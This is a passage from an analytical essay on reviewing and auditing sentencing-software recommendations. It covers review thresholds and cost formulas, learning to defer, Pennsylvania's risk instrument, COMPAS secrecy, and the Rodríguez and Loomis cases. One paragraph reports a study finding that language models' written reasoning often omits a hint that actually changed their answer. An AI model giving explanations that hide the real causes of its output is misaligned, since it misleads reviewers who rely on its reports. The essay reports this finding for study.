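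Conformal intervals are wider when the sample is small. With fewer than 19 cases in the second group, a 95% split conformal interval is infinite and flags nothing. *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) found in simulations that the largest relative reduction in width tended to come between 50 and 100 cases. The method is therefore least likely to flag a recommendation for offences with few past cases, where a magistrate most needs a warning.

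Old cases enlarge the reference set but may reflect practices that courts have abandoned. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) calls this drift a common challenge in judicial sentencing and uses a model that updates as new cases arrive. Updating keeps the reference set close to current practice, even where that practice is unjust.

If past judges punished one group too severely, their sentences make further severity towards that group look normal. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2017 US Sentencing Commission finding that Black men received sentences 19.1% longer on average than similarly situated white men. That would add about four and a half months to a 24-month sentence. If the reference set matches offenders by race, or by facts closely associated with race, the longer sentence becomes the standard of comparison. If the set combines all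 offenders, the extra months are visible in principle, but far too few to reach a threshold of a 20-month gap or a twofold ratio.

Even when race is left out of the comparison, the other facts can still be biased. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that, after a change in the sentencing guidelines, many more cases had a recorded drug weight just above the threshold for harsher treatment, and that the increase was larger for Black and Hispanic defendants. A test that accepts the recorded weight will compare those defendants with others above the threshold, so their sentences will look ordinary.

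The choice of comparable cases can build unequal treatment into the test more directly. According to the Chief Judge, the Sabah and Sarawak tool used age, gender and nationality as inputs, while Meyer and colleagues list age, gender and citizenship among the facts that should make no difference. A test that matched cases on the Malaysian inputs would compare a foreign offender with other foreign offenders. If magistrates had always given foreigners an extra three months, the test would treat those three months as part of the normal sentence.

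## Choosing which recommendations to send for review

When a court changes its threshold, it also changes its reviewers' workload, because someone has to examine every recommendation that crosses it. A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between workload and missed errors. Suppose a court's software makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and 300 of them are wrong by enough to matter. The court flags 60% of the wrong recommendations (180) and 8% of the 9,700 sound ones (776). Reviewers then have to examine 956 recommendations, only 19% of which are wrong, and they never see the other 120 errors.

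About four in five flagged recommendations will need no correction. Sound recommendations outnumber wrong ones by about 32 to one, so mistakenly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

If reviewers correct half of the wrong recommendations they see, they correct 90 of the 300. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the court both flags and corrects:

catch rate = share of errors flagged × share of flagged errors corrected = 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

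Perfect reviewers could raise this to 60% at most, and perfect flags to 50%. Now suppose the court loosens the threshold enough to flag 80% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Original threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged | 180 | 240 |
| Sound recommendations flagged | 776 | 1,940 |
| Total flags | 956 | 2,180 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 11% |
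| Errors left unflagged | 120 | 60 |
| Errors corrected, if reviewers correct half | 90 | 120 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 40% |

The looser threshold corrects 30 more errors but requires 1,224 more reviews, or about 41 for each additional correction. The original threshold needed about 11 reviews per correction. The comparison also assumes that reviewers stay as careful when they have more than twice as much to do. If the court only has enough staff for 956 half-hour reviews, 2,180 flags leave about 13 minutes each. If shorter reviews reduce the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct from 50% to below 37.5%, the court would correct fewer errors than with the original threshold.

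Reviewers can also make a sound recommendation worse. If they did this to one in twenty of the 776 false alarms, they would create about 39 new errors while correcting 90 existing ones.

### When a review is worth its cost

A court can work out which recommendations to review by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, *H* the harm if nobody corrects it, *c* the chance that a review would correct it, and *K* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected harm is *pH*. With one, the court pays *K* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer fails to correct, so the total is *K* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H*. The review is worthwhile if the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

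*p* > *K* ÷ (*cH*)

To use this, the court has to express harm and cost in the same unit. Suppose it would carry out 40 reviews to prevent one error. Then *H* is 40 times *K*, and if reviewers correct half of the errors they see, the court should review any recommendation with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. In the invented example, 19% of the flagged recommendations are wrong, so reviewing them is worthwhile on average. Of the extra 1,224 that the looser threshold would flag, 60 are wrong. This is 4.9%, just under the 5% cutoff, so the court should not review them.

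Harsh and lenient errors get different thresholds if they do different amounts of harm. A court that would carry out 40 reviews to prevent a harsh error but only 10 to prevent a lenient one has thresholds of 5% and 20%. It would then review a recommendation with a 10% chance of being too harsh, but not one with a 10% chance of being too lenient. The threshold also depends on the size of the possible error. If a mistake of ten months justifies 40 reviews and the harm grows in proportion, a mistake of five years justifies 240, and the threshold falls to about 0.8%. That is below the 1.3% error rate among unflagged recommendations in the example, so the court should probably review every recommendation where a mistake could add five years to somebody's sentence, whether or not it is flagged.

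None of the tests for outliers gives *p*, the probability that a recommendation is wrong. If a recommendation is 20 months above the median, the court can't tell from that distance alone whether it is 20% or 50% likely to be wrong. The court could estimate *p* from the share of earlier recommendations about as far from the median that its reviewers judged to be mistaken, but any mistakes the reviewers made would carry over into the estimate.

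The burden of a review also varies. When reviewers are busy, each case sent to them delays the others, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a computer science paper on sharing work between software and human experts, treats the burden as depending on the state of the queue. In sentencing, part of that burden may fall on the defendant. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed judges in Pennsylvania, where a background report on a defendant can take 60 days or longer. One refused to make a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". A review that took that long would finish too late to help someone in custody who faces a one-month sentence, even if it was certain to find an error.

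### Should harsh errors count for more?

The formula works with any values for the two harms, and people disagree about what those values should be. One view is that courts should correct harsh errors first, because a prisoner who serves an unjustified extra year can't get it back, and the state inflicted the loss. Criminal trials already favour the defendant for similar reasons, but *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution* observes that in the United States defendants lose those protections after conviction, when they may face many years in prison. Giving more weight to harsh errors would extend some of that protection to sentencing.

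Mercy provides another argument for the same view, although showing mercy doesn't always mean correcting an error. Dagan and Baron (2023), in *The Compassionate Computer*, distinguish "justice" mercy from "pure" mercy. Justice mercy still depends on proportionality. For example, an offender who would suffer unusually harshly in prison may deserve a shorter term because each month punishes him more. Dagan and Baron argue that a deductive algorithm, which applies stated rules, can include justice mercy as long as that mercy can be reduced to such a calculation. Pure mercy departs from what justice requires and is unpredictable, so they think it can enter mainly through an inductive algorithm, which learns from past decisions.

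The distinction affects what a flag means. If the rules include a reduction for serious illness and the software has failed to apply it, the recommendation is too harsh and a reviewer can explain why. A reviewer has no comparable rule for judging pure mercy. If a system learned to recommend mercy occasionally, those recommendations would fall well below the usual sentence, and a test that treated both directions alike would flag them as lenient outliers.

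The best objection to putting harsh errors first is that leniency may be applied unequally. Reviewers may sympathise more easily with some offenders than others, and looking harder for excessive sentences gives them more chances to act on that sympathy. Pruss cites evidence from Kentucky that judges ignored lenient recommendations about pretrial release more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. *When Mercy Discriminates* argues, however, that attempts to achieve equality by giving up leniency have often led to harsher sentences, with disparities as bad as before or worse. It recommends broad categories of eligibility, which have worked in clemency and compassionate release. A court could similarly review every drug possession recommendation above a certain length instead of letting reviewers choose. This would make access to review equal, but reviewers would still decide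 whose sentence to reduce.

Others would treat harsh and lenient errors alike. *Sentencing by Computer* (2018), which favours computerised sentencing, attributes sentences that are "too harsh or too soft" to the same failure to capture what judges know. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances, giving either of them the wrong sentence violates equal treatment. A token penalty for a serious assault also wrongs the victim, and an offender released too early may hurt somebody else.

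Sentences that are too long or too short by the same number of months needn't do equal harm. An extra year in prison certainly harms the prisoner, while a year too few often only slightly raises the chance of another crime. If early release raises that chance by one percentage point, the crime would have to be a hundred times as bad as a year in prison for the expected harms to match. This is conceivable for a killing but hardly for a stolen bicycle. Public safety is therefore a better argument for weighting the two errors equally in cases of serious violence than in the minor cases where courts have tended to try sentencing software. The victim's complaint about a token penalty, however, doesn't depend on any future crime.

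A stricter rule would allow reviewers to lower a recommendation but never to raise it. The offender could then only gain from a review, however severe the reviewer. Under this rule, the magistrate in *Denis* could not have added two months to the recommended ten. *Should We Be Merciful to the Merciless* offers some support for treating the two directions differently. It argues that mercy is a legitimate element of sentencing, separate from justice, and that judges may sometimes depart from strict retribution out of mercy. Few people would claim that judges may also be harsher than justice requires.

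But a ban on upward overrides would stop reviewers from correcting even obvious lenient errors. If a clerk enters half a gram of heroin instead of half a kilogram, the reviewer would have to approve a sentence that everyone involved knows is far too short. The court could let the reviewer correct the input and rerun the software. That would fix typing errors, but it wouldn't help when the software has no field for a relevant fact. Under the cost rule, *c* would be zero for every remaining lenient error, so there would be no point in flagging them. The designers might also raise all recommendations, expecting reviewers to lower them, and an offender whose reviewer paid little attention would serve the extra time. A ban is hard to justify because a court can give harsh errors more weight and still let reviewers correct lenient ones.

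### Learning when to ask a human

A fixed threshold ignores how good the reviewer is. Some recommendations are doubtful, but the judge would do no better, while others contain the kind of mistake that a judge would spot in a minute. Computer scientists have developed methods called learning to defer, in which a program learns from past cases when to give its own answer and when to pass the decision to a human. In its simplest form, the program estimates two expected errors for a case with facts *x*, its own, *E*ₘ(*x*), and the human's, *E*ₕ(*x*). It passes the case on if:

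*E*ₕ(*x*) + cost of asking < *E*ₘ(*x*)

In a courtroom the judge decides every case anyway, so passing a case on would mean withholding the recommendation or requiring a fuller review.

Recent versions take account of reviewers' limits. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's performance varies with the amount of work they have already done. Its program takes cases one at a time and considers both the new case and the person's cumulative workload before each decision. Its designers set a minimum and maximum workload instead of adjusting a threshold until the number of cases looks right. The program was built for images. Applied to sentencing, the same method could send a recommendation to a reviewer in the morning and let an identical one through in the afternoon. This may use the reviewer's time efficiently, but the offender whose recommendation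 was not reviewed would have good reason to object.

A more basic obstacle is that these methods need a record of which past answers were right, and courts don't have one. If the court trained the program on its judges' own sentences as the correct answers, the judges would be right by definition and *E*ₕ(*x*) would always be zero. The program would then learn to predict disagreement instead of error, and would send a judge every case where the predicted disagreement exceeded the cost of asking. Sentences agreed by several judges working independently would be a better standard, but they would be expensive to obtain.

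Such a program also learns from a biased selection of cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a system that improves while in use, but receives human feedback late and only on the cases it sends for review. If a court's program wrongly classified its recommendations for traffic offences as safe, it would stop sending them, and no reviewer could discover the mistake.

### Random checks of unflagged recommendations

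The court can avoid that problem by sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged recommendations. In the invented example, 9,044 recommendations get no flag and 120 of them are wrong. A 5% random sample contains about 452 cases and, on average, six errors. The chance that it contains none is only about 0.2%, so if reviewers recognise the errors they see, they will almost certainly find some that the flags missed.

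Six errors are too few to estimate precisely how many the flags missed. Multiplying by 20 gives the correct figure of 120, but if reviewers found exactly six, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 45 misses to about 260. The court would know only that its flags caught between 41% and 80% of errors. Pooling five years of samples would narrow the range to about 80 to 170 misses a year, assuming neither the software nor sentencing practice changed.

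Reviewers who overlook errors can distort the estimate further. They are likely to miss more errors in the unflagged group, because those recommendations look ordinary. A reviewer who reads only the form, for example, will approve the threatened courier's ten months. The flags will then appear to catch a larger share of errors than they do. If reviewers recognised half of the errors in both groups, the court would undercount the errors but still estimate correctly that 60% of them are flagged. Reviewers should therefore see the full case file. The court should also mix the random cases with the flagged ones without marking which are which, because a reviewer who knows that the software found nothing unusual may look less carefully.

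Random review is a poor way to correct errors. If reviewers correct half of the six, the court carries out about 150 reviews per correction, compared with about 11 for flagged cases. Random review is useful because it helps the court learn about its threshold. A court that wants more information from the same number of reviews can sample more heavily where it suspects problems, such as offences with few past cases, and then adjust the totals for the uneven sampling.

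### Pennsylvania's risk instrument

Pennsylvania has tried using software to pick out sentencing cases that need a closer look. Its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument estimates the risk that an offender will be convicted again within three years, and prompts the judge to seek more information if that risk is unusually low or high. It doesn't recommend a sentence or check whether one is an outlier. State lawmakers ordered such an instrument in 2010 to help reduce the prison population through alternative punishments, and the state's sentencing commission voted seven to two to approve it in September 2019, according to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019).

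The instrument adds up points for age, gender, past and current convictions and any juvenile record, to a maximum of 18. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) defines a score below 5 as low risk (about 18% of offenders) and a score of 12 or more as high risk (about 4%). The other 78% get no flag. According to Pruss, offenders under 21 receive five points for their age alone, so none can count as low risk. A 19-year-old with a clean record will therefore never get a flag, even though many judges would consider such a person an obvious candidate for an alternative to prison.

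The Commission's proposal shows how the threshold determines the workload. The Commission expected to flag about 9,750 cases a year. Under the previous proposal, high risk began at 10 points and covered roughly 16% of offenders, so raising the threshold to 12 removed about 5,000 flags a year. The Commission also asked the public whether it should tie the instrument to funding for the extra reports, but Pruss found that the probation departments that would have to write them received no additional money.

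A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University had reviewed the instrument and recommended using it only to identify low-risk offenders. They found that 16% of the people it classed as low risk reoffended, but that 48% of those it classed as high risk did not. The Commission replied that the students had considered only one kind of accuracy, and that of the people who reoffended, the instrument had classed 77% as high risk. But the table behind that figure divides 45,852 offenders almost equally between low and high risk, whereas the adopted cut points put only about 4% in the high-risk group. We can therefore learn little from the 77% about the group that judges would see flagged. The students' 48% may have the same weakness, because the Commission's table gives the same figure.

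The Commission preferred to flag anyone more than one standard deviation from the average score rather than choose cut points by weighing false positives against false negatives, which it called a "political/unsystematic process". But any cut point produces some ratio of false positives to false negatives, so using a statistical convention still sets that ratio, without anybody having to defend it. The Commission then departed from its convention by raising the high-risk line to 12 to improve accuracy.

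After objections that a high-risk label would prejudice judges, the Commission also stopped showing them the risk category. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation* specifies the same note for both groups, "Additional Information Recommended". This protects offenders from the label, but the judge can't tell from the note whether to look for reasons for leniency or for concern. Some judges may guess anyway. One told Pruss that the note might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant is, because people know the form comes from a risk tool.

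Courts began using the instrument in July 2020, and judges largely ignored it. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report. The Commission also found no resulting change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but those who did were probably more interested in such tools than their colleagues, which makes the finding more convincing.

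Many of the judges had settled habits and didn't want to change them. Some ordered a report in every trial case, some only in serious ones, and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that the judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Others didn't know where the note appeared on the form, or that the instrument existed. The Commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. In the cost rule, *c* was close to zero, and no choice of cut points could have made the flags worthwhile.

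The 2026 text of the Pennsylvania Statutes still requires the adoption of an instrument, although the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *HB1799* (2019) would have repealed that requirement. The Pennsylvania Code requires the Commission to re-validate the instrument every three years. A score can pass this kind of test by predicting reconvictions accurately, even if no judge reads the note it produces.

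## Auditing a single flagged recommendation

A flag in Pennsylvania prompted the judge to ask for more information but did not indicate what to look for. An audit gives the reviewer a sequence of checks, only the first of which has to happen before she sees the recommendation. An invented burglary case shows how an audit might work.

### From the flag to the written reasons

Suppose a court's software calculates sentences for household burglary with a published formula:

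months = 8 × 1.5ⁿ × 0.8 (for a guilty plea) × 1.25 (if the offender was on bail)

A man of 29 has pleaded guilty to taking jewellery from an empty house. His form shows three earlier burglary convictions (*n* = 3) and that he was on bail, so the software recommends 8 × 3.375 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 27 months. The court flags this recommendation because it is more than twice the median sentence for household burglary, which is 12 months. This rule compares him with all burglars, whatever their records.

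The judge first reads the file and writes down a provisional sentence with her main reasons. The software has to hide its number until she has finished, because a number seen first tends to pull later judgments towards it. It should also hide the direction of the flag, since a judge who knows that the recommendation is unusually harsh can guess a good deal about the number. She writes 15 months and notes two earlier burglaries, the guilty plea, the bail and the man's return of the jewellery. As in the earlier example of the courier, her number can show that she disagrees with the software but not which of them is right, since she may, for instance, have misread the file.

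She then opens the form and compares each entry with the original document. The form lists three burglary convictions, dated 14 March 2019, 9 May 2019 and 2 November 2022, but the court record contains only two. The man pleaded guilty to the first burglary in March 2019 and was sentenced in May, and two databases stored that conviction under different dates. Both entries have the same case number, so a reviewer can find the duplicate by matching case numbers but not by looking for repeated dates.

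Mistakes like this are a known weakness of sentencing data. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) warn that typing errors, missing data and faulty merging of databases are common when people enter data by hand. COMPAS, the risk tool they studied and the one used in the *Loomis* case, collects 137 variables. Input errors can also make a score too lenient. The paper cites a case involving another scoring system, in which an error led to the release of a dangerous person who committed a murder while on bail.

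A reviewer who compares the form with the file can't find a mistake in the file itself, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. The defendant might spot it, so the judge should show him the form. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited a state appeal court's observation that nobody is better placed than the defendant to refute, explain or add to a report about him.

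Next, the judge runs the software twice. With the original form, it should return 27 months again. If it doesn't, somebody copied the number wrongly or the software has changed. With the corrected form, it returns 18 months, so the duplicate added nine months. Rerunning the software can reveal calculation and copying errors, but not a bad formula. If 1.5 is too large a multiplier for each earlier conviction, the software will repeat that mistake every time.

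The lawyers also disagree about whether the defendant was on bail at the time of the burglary. The prosecution relies on the form, and the defence says that prosecutors had dropped the earlier charge the day before. When the judge changes only that entry, the recommendation falls by 3.6 months, from 18 to 14.4. That difference easily justifies asking for the court order, which supports the defence. If she had tried this before removing the duplicate, the recommendation would have fallen by 5.4 months, because the formula multiplies its factors. A reviewer should therefore correct known errors before testing disputed facts. The test measures how much the recommendation depends on a fact, not whether the fact is true. Changing one entry at a time can also miss two entries that matter only in combination.

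The judge then uses the corrected facts to find the most similar past cases, and reads them. She should decide what counts as similar before she sees the sentences, or she may choose the cases that support her own view. Eight burglars with two earlier convictions, a guilty plea and no bail received sentences of 10 to 20 months, with a median of 14. The full judgments show that the two longest sentences went to people who had broken into occupied houses at night, so those cases aren't good comparisons. Reading the cases can show that the software has treated different kinds of offenders alike, or that it had very few similar cases to learn from. But the comparison wouldn't reveal whether all eight sentences were too severe.

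Last, she lists the relevant facts the software never received. The form has no field for the return of the jewellery, or for the treatment the man has begun for a gambling addiction. Because the court has published the formula, she knows that a guilty plea reduces a sentence by 20%, and she can ask whether returning the jewellery deserves more or less than that. She also has to avoid counting a fact twice. If most burglars who pleaded guilty in the past had returned what they took, the 20% may already include some credit for it. She can list only the facts she knows about, so this step would not help the courier in the earlier example if he was too frightened to mention the threat to his family.

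Her provisional 15 months assumed that the burglar was on bail. She lowers it to 13 and gives her reasons:

> The software recommended 27 months. Its form counted one conviction twice because two databases held it under different dates. Correcting that error reduces the recommendation to 18 months. The form also listed the offender as on bail. I find that he was not, which reduces the recommendation to 14.4 months. Eight similar offenders received between 10 and 20 months. Before seeing any recommendation, I had written down 15 months, mistakenly believing that he was on bail. The software had no information about the return of the jewellery or the treatment for gambling, and I have given credit for both. The sentence is 13 months.

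The court keeps both versions of the form, every output, the software version number and the dated provisional sentence, so an appeal court can see what changed and why. Written reasons don't prove what persuaded a judge, but a dated provisional sentence is hard to invent afterwards. Somebody must also correct the database, or the duplicate will return if the man is sentenced again.

### When the formula is secret

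The judge in the burglary case could recompute the recommendation by hand, which she couldn't do with COMPAS because its maker, Northpointe, treats the weights as a trade secret.

A reviewer also cannot safely recompute a COMPAS score from the published guide. The guide contains an equation in which the score for violent reoffending falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. Rudin and colleagues tested this with data from Broward County, Florida, by looking at people whose records should have given them the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide was right, those scores should have fallen in a straight line as age increased. Instead, the general reoffending score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The rate of decline in the violent reoffending score also changed with age.

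Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, doubted that anyone would read an equation that way. Their reconstruction is a conjecture that only Northpointe can confirm. But a reviewer who trusted the guide could easily have marked correct scores as wrong or missed real errors.

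Rudin and colleagues also found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low scores. They couldn't tell whether the cause was wrong data, a miscalculation or a formula that gives little weight to criminal records. A reviewer would face the same difficulty with any one of these people, whose low scores can lead to recommendations that are too lenient.

Secrecy also affects the last step of the audit. Rudin and colleagues argue that a judge who doesn't know how much a criminal record adds to a score can't work out how much a new drug treatment programme should change it. She can either ignore the score or follow it with a small adjustment that is little better than a guess.

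According to Northpointe, every agency that uses its instruments has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues point out that "the agency" doesn't include the person being scored. In *Loomis*, the sentencing judge didn't have the weights either.

Rudin and colleagues see no need for secret formulas, because simple models based on age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well. A judge could memorise some of these models. The strongest argument for secrecy is that companies need some protection to invest in such tools. Rudin and colleagues accept that this is reasonable for a company, but they answer that academics would do the work for free.

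### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes a case in which a prisoner did much of the audit himself. Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery at a car dealership, in which an employee died. By July 2016, he had spent 26 years in prison in New York, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board still refused to release him that month, and its concerns included his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

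Rodríguez could see the answers on his assessment. Question 19 asked the evaluator, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The evaluator had ticked yes. This looked wrong, but without the weights Rodríguez couldn't tell whether it mattered. So he compared his form with those of prisoners who had similar backgrounds, and found one who matched him on everything except question 19. A reassessment then changed another prisoner's answer to that question from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

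That reassessment amounted to changing one disputed fact and rerunning the software. Rodríguez had no access to the software, so he had to find a man who had already been reassessed that way. The result doesn't prove that his own score would have fallen by seven points, because the same answer might count differently when combined with other answers. But it was good evidence that question 19 mattered a great deal.

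The prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should be changed before Rodríguez's next hearing, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he went before the board again with the same score, and this time the board granted him parole.

The second decision shows that a high score did not make release impossible, so the score may not have been the only reason for the refusal in July. The account also comes mainly from Rodríguez and from a lawyer who opposes trade secrets in criminal cases. Still, the prison's own coordinator accepted that the answer was wrong. A prisoner who received only the score would have had nothing to dispute, but Rodríguez found the mistake because he could read the inputs. He could argue that it was important because other prisoners let him read their inputs.

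But access to the inputs wasn't enough to correct the score. The people who recognised the error didn't rerun the assessment, and the board, which could have disregarded the score, received it unchanged. Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) reports that in May 2023 the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the lack of transparency around the New York parole board's version of COMPAS.

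Courts could give defendants more access without making a company's code public. Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, argues that the law should not privilege trade secrets in criminal proceedings at all. In the Washington Monthly article, she proposes a protective order that would let the defence examine the software but not share what it learns. The maker of STRmix, a DNA analysis program, already offers defendants its source code on these terms and claims 54% of the American market. Examining the code can reveal faults that no check of the inputs would find. After a federal judge ordered New York City to hand over the code of another DNA program, expert witnesses soon discovered an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

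### Why a system's explanation is weak evidence

Some systems explain their recommendations, often by listing the facts that contributed most. For the burglar, such a list would put his criminal record at the top, because three convictions multiply the starting point by 1.5³, or about 3.4. The list would describe the calculation accurately, but it would also make the 27 months look more convincing, since a long record is an accepted reason for a long sentence. The number of convictions is wrong, and the reviewer can discover this only by comparing the form with the court record.

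An explanation may also be wrong about the calculation. If the formula is secret or very complicated, analysts often fit a simpler model to its outputs and read that model's weights instead. ProPublica, an American news organisation, did something like this in 2016 when it concluded that being Black raised a defendant's COMPAS score even after allowing for criminal record and sex. Its model assumed that age had a linear effect on scores. Rudin and colleagues argue that the real effect seems to be nonlinear, so the model could have attributed an effect of age to race. When they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. This doesn't establish that COMPAS is fair, but it shows that an explanation based on a second model can depend on an unchecked assumption. The same danger exists when a court buys software to explain its sentencing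 software.

The reasons a language model gives for a recommendation may not be the ones that produced it, even though its fluent explanations can make it look easy to audit. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and a multiple-choice test differs greatly from sentencing, so these rates may not apply to a model that a court would use today. But a reviewer cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it gives the real reasons for a recommendation.

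Suppose a court gives a language model the case papers, including the prosecutor's request for 30 months. The model recommends 28 months and writes three paragraphs about the seriousness of the offence. To test whether the request affected the recommendation, the reviewer can remove it, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. Because a language model may give different answers to identical papers, she should run each version perhaps twenty times and compare the averages. If the average falls from 28 months to 16 without the request, the request affected the recommendation, even if the model's explanation doesn't mention it.

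An explanation can still help a reviewer decide where to look first. If it mentions a knife that appears nowhere in the file, she has found an error in a few seconds, but she learns very little from an explanation that contains nothing suspicious.

### Choosing the reviewer

The sentencing judge is the obvious auditor, but a court could also use a second judge, a panel or someone who is not a judge.

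| Reviewer | Information | Independence | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing judge | Heard the case | Low if she has already seen the recommendation | Already knows the file | Can change the sentence |
| Second judge | Has the file, but didn't attend the hearing | Higher if she doesn't know her colleague's view | Must read the file from the beginning | Usually advisory |
| Panel | Heard the case if its members sat together | Depends on members writing down their views separately | Uses the most judicial time | Can change the sentence if it is the sentencing court |
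| Non-judicial auditor | May have the formula and data from other cases | Independent of the judge, but perhaps not of the agency that bought the software | Can specialise in audits | Can correct the form, but not the sentence |

No reviewer is best at every step. An auditor with access to several databases would probably have found the duplicate conviction faster than the judge, and could rerun the software without taking up court time. But the auditor can't decide how much credit the burglar deserves for returning the jewellery. It makes sense for the auditor to check the inputs and recompute the output while the judge writes her provisional sentence without having seen the recommendation, and for the judge to then do the remaining steps. The auditor should send her the corrected form even if the recommendation hardly changes, because she may have relied on the same wrong fact.

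This division would fail if the auditor could only suggest corrections. Rodríguez convinced the coordinator, but his score stayed the same. A court should withhold any recommendation with an unresolved input error. That way, an agency that is slow to correct the form cannot use its software in that case.

A second judge is more useful for the parts of the audit that call for judgment. She can write her own provisional sentence without seeing the recommendation or her colleague's sentence. If the two judges write 14 and 15 months and the software recommends 27, the court has better reason to suspect the software than if the judges write 14 and 30. Reading every flagged file twice would take a lot of judges' time, so a court might use second judges only for recommendations where a mistake could add years to a sentence. In some Chinese courts, court leaders provide the second opinion, but a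 junior judge may find it hard to disagree with a superior.

Whether a panel finds more errors than a single judge depends on how it votes. Suppose each of three judges has a 50% chance of noticing the duplicate conviction, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But if the panel acts only when a majority notices, the chance that it acts is 50%, no better than with one judge. For a mistake that anyone can verify from the record, a single objection should be enough to stop the recommendation. A majority vote is reasonable for a disagreement about how severely to punish burglary, because no document can settle it. The 87.5% also assumes that each judge reads the file. If two of them rely on the third, the chance of noticing the error falls to 50%.

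*Loomis* shows the weakness of leaving everything to the sentencing judge. After sentencing, the judge said he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, but he had no recorded provisional sentence to compare with the final one, so the only direct evidence was his own account of his reasoning.

### What *Loomis* requires

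Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences that came to six years in prison and five under supervision.

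Loomis argued that the use of a secret formula violated his constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that the right existed but distinguished his case from earlier decisions, which had protected defendants from reports they were not allowed to see. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, and it listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how many times police had arrested him. He could verify those answers and argue that other information made the scores wrong. The court did not require Northpointe to disclose the weights in its formula.

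A Wisconsin defendant can check the inputs to a COMPAS risk score but can't recompute the score. Checking the inputs would help a defendant whose form listed the same conviction twice, but it wouldn't help much if the formula was at fault. In State v. Loomis, a defense expert testified that the sentencing court didn't even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

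The court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and that it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. A judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack stated a stricter limit in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it.

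Other states have set different limits. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) describes *State v Gauthier*, in which Maine's highest court treated a high score on a risk tool other than COMPAS as an aggravating factor in a 60-year sentence for murder. A Wisconsin judge who used COMPAS to increase a sentence would violate the first *Loomis* limit.

The limits in *Loomis* fit a risk score better than a recommended number of months, which concerns only severity. The court set them because the designers of COMPAS intended it for treatment and supervision, and because predicting new crimes serves only some of the purposes of punishment. Software built to predict proportionate sentences might avoid that objection, so *Loomis* neither permits nor forbids it. It would still be sensible to apply the rule that other factors must independently support the sentence.

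Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the tool uses group data to assess an individual, and that studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The judge must also learn that the tool was intended for corrections officials, not sentencing courts, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The court expected these warnings to change as evidence accumulated. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, supports regular retesting because offender populations change over time.

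Warnings give a judge a reason to doubt the score but no indication of how far to discount it. If a score of 9 might be too high for a particular defendant, she still doesn't know whether to treat it as an 8 or a 4. The court noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool can't account for, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. The 10% is an expected overall rate for corrections staff, so it doesn't help a judge identify which score to reject.

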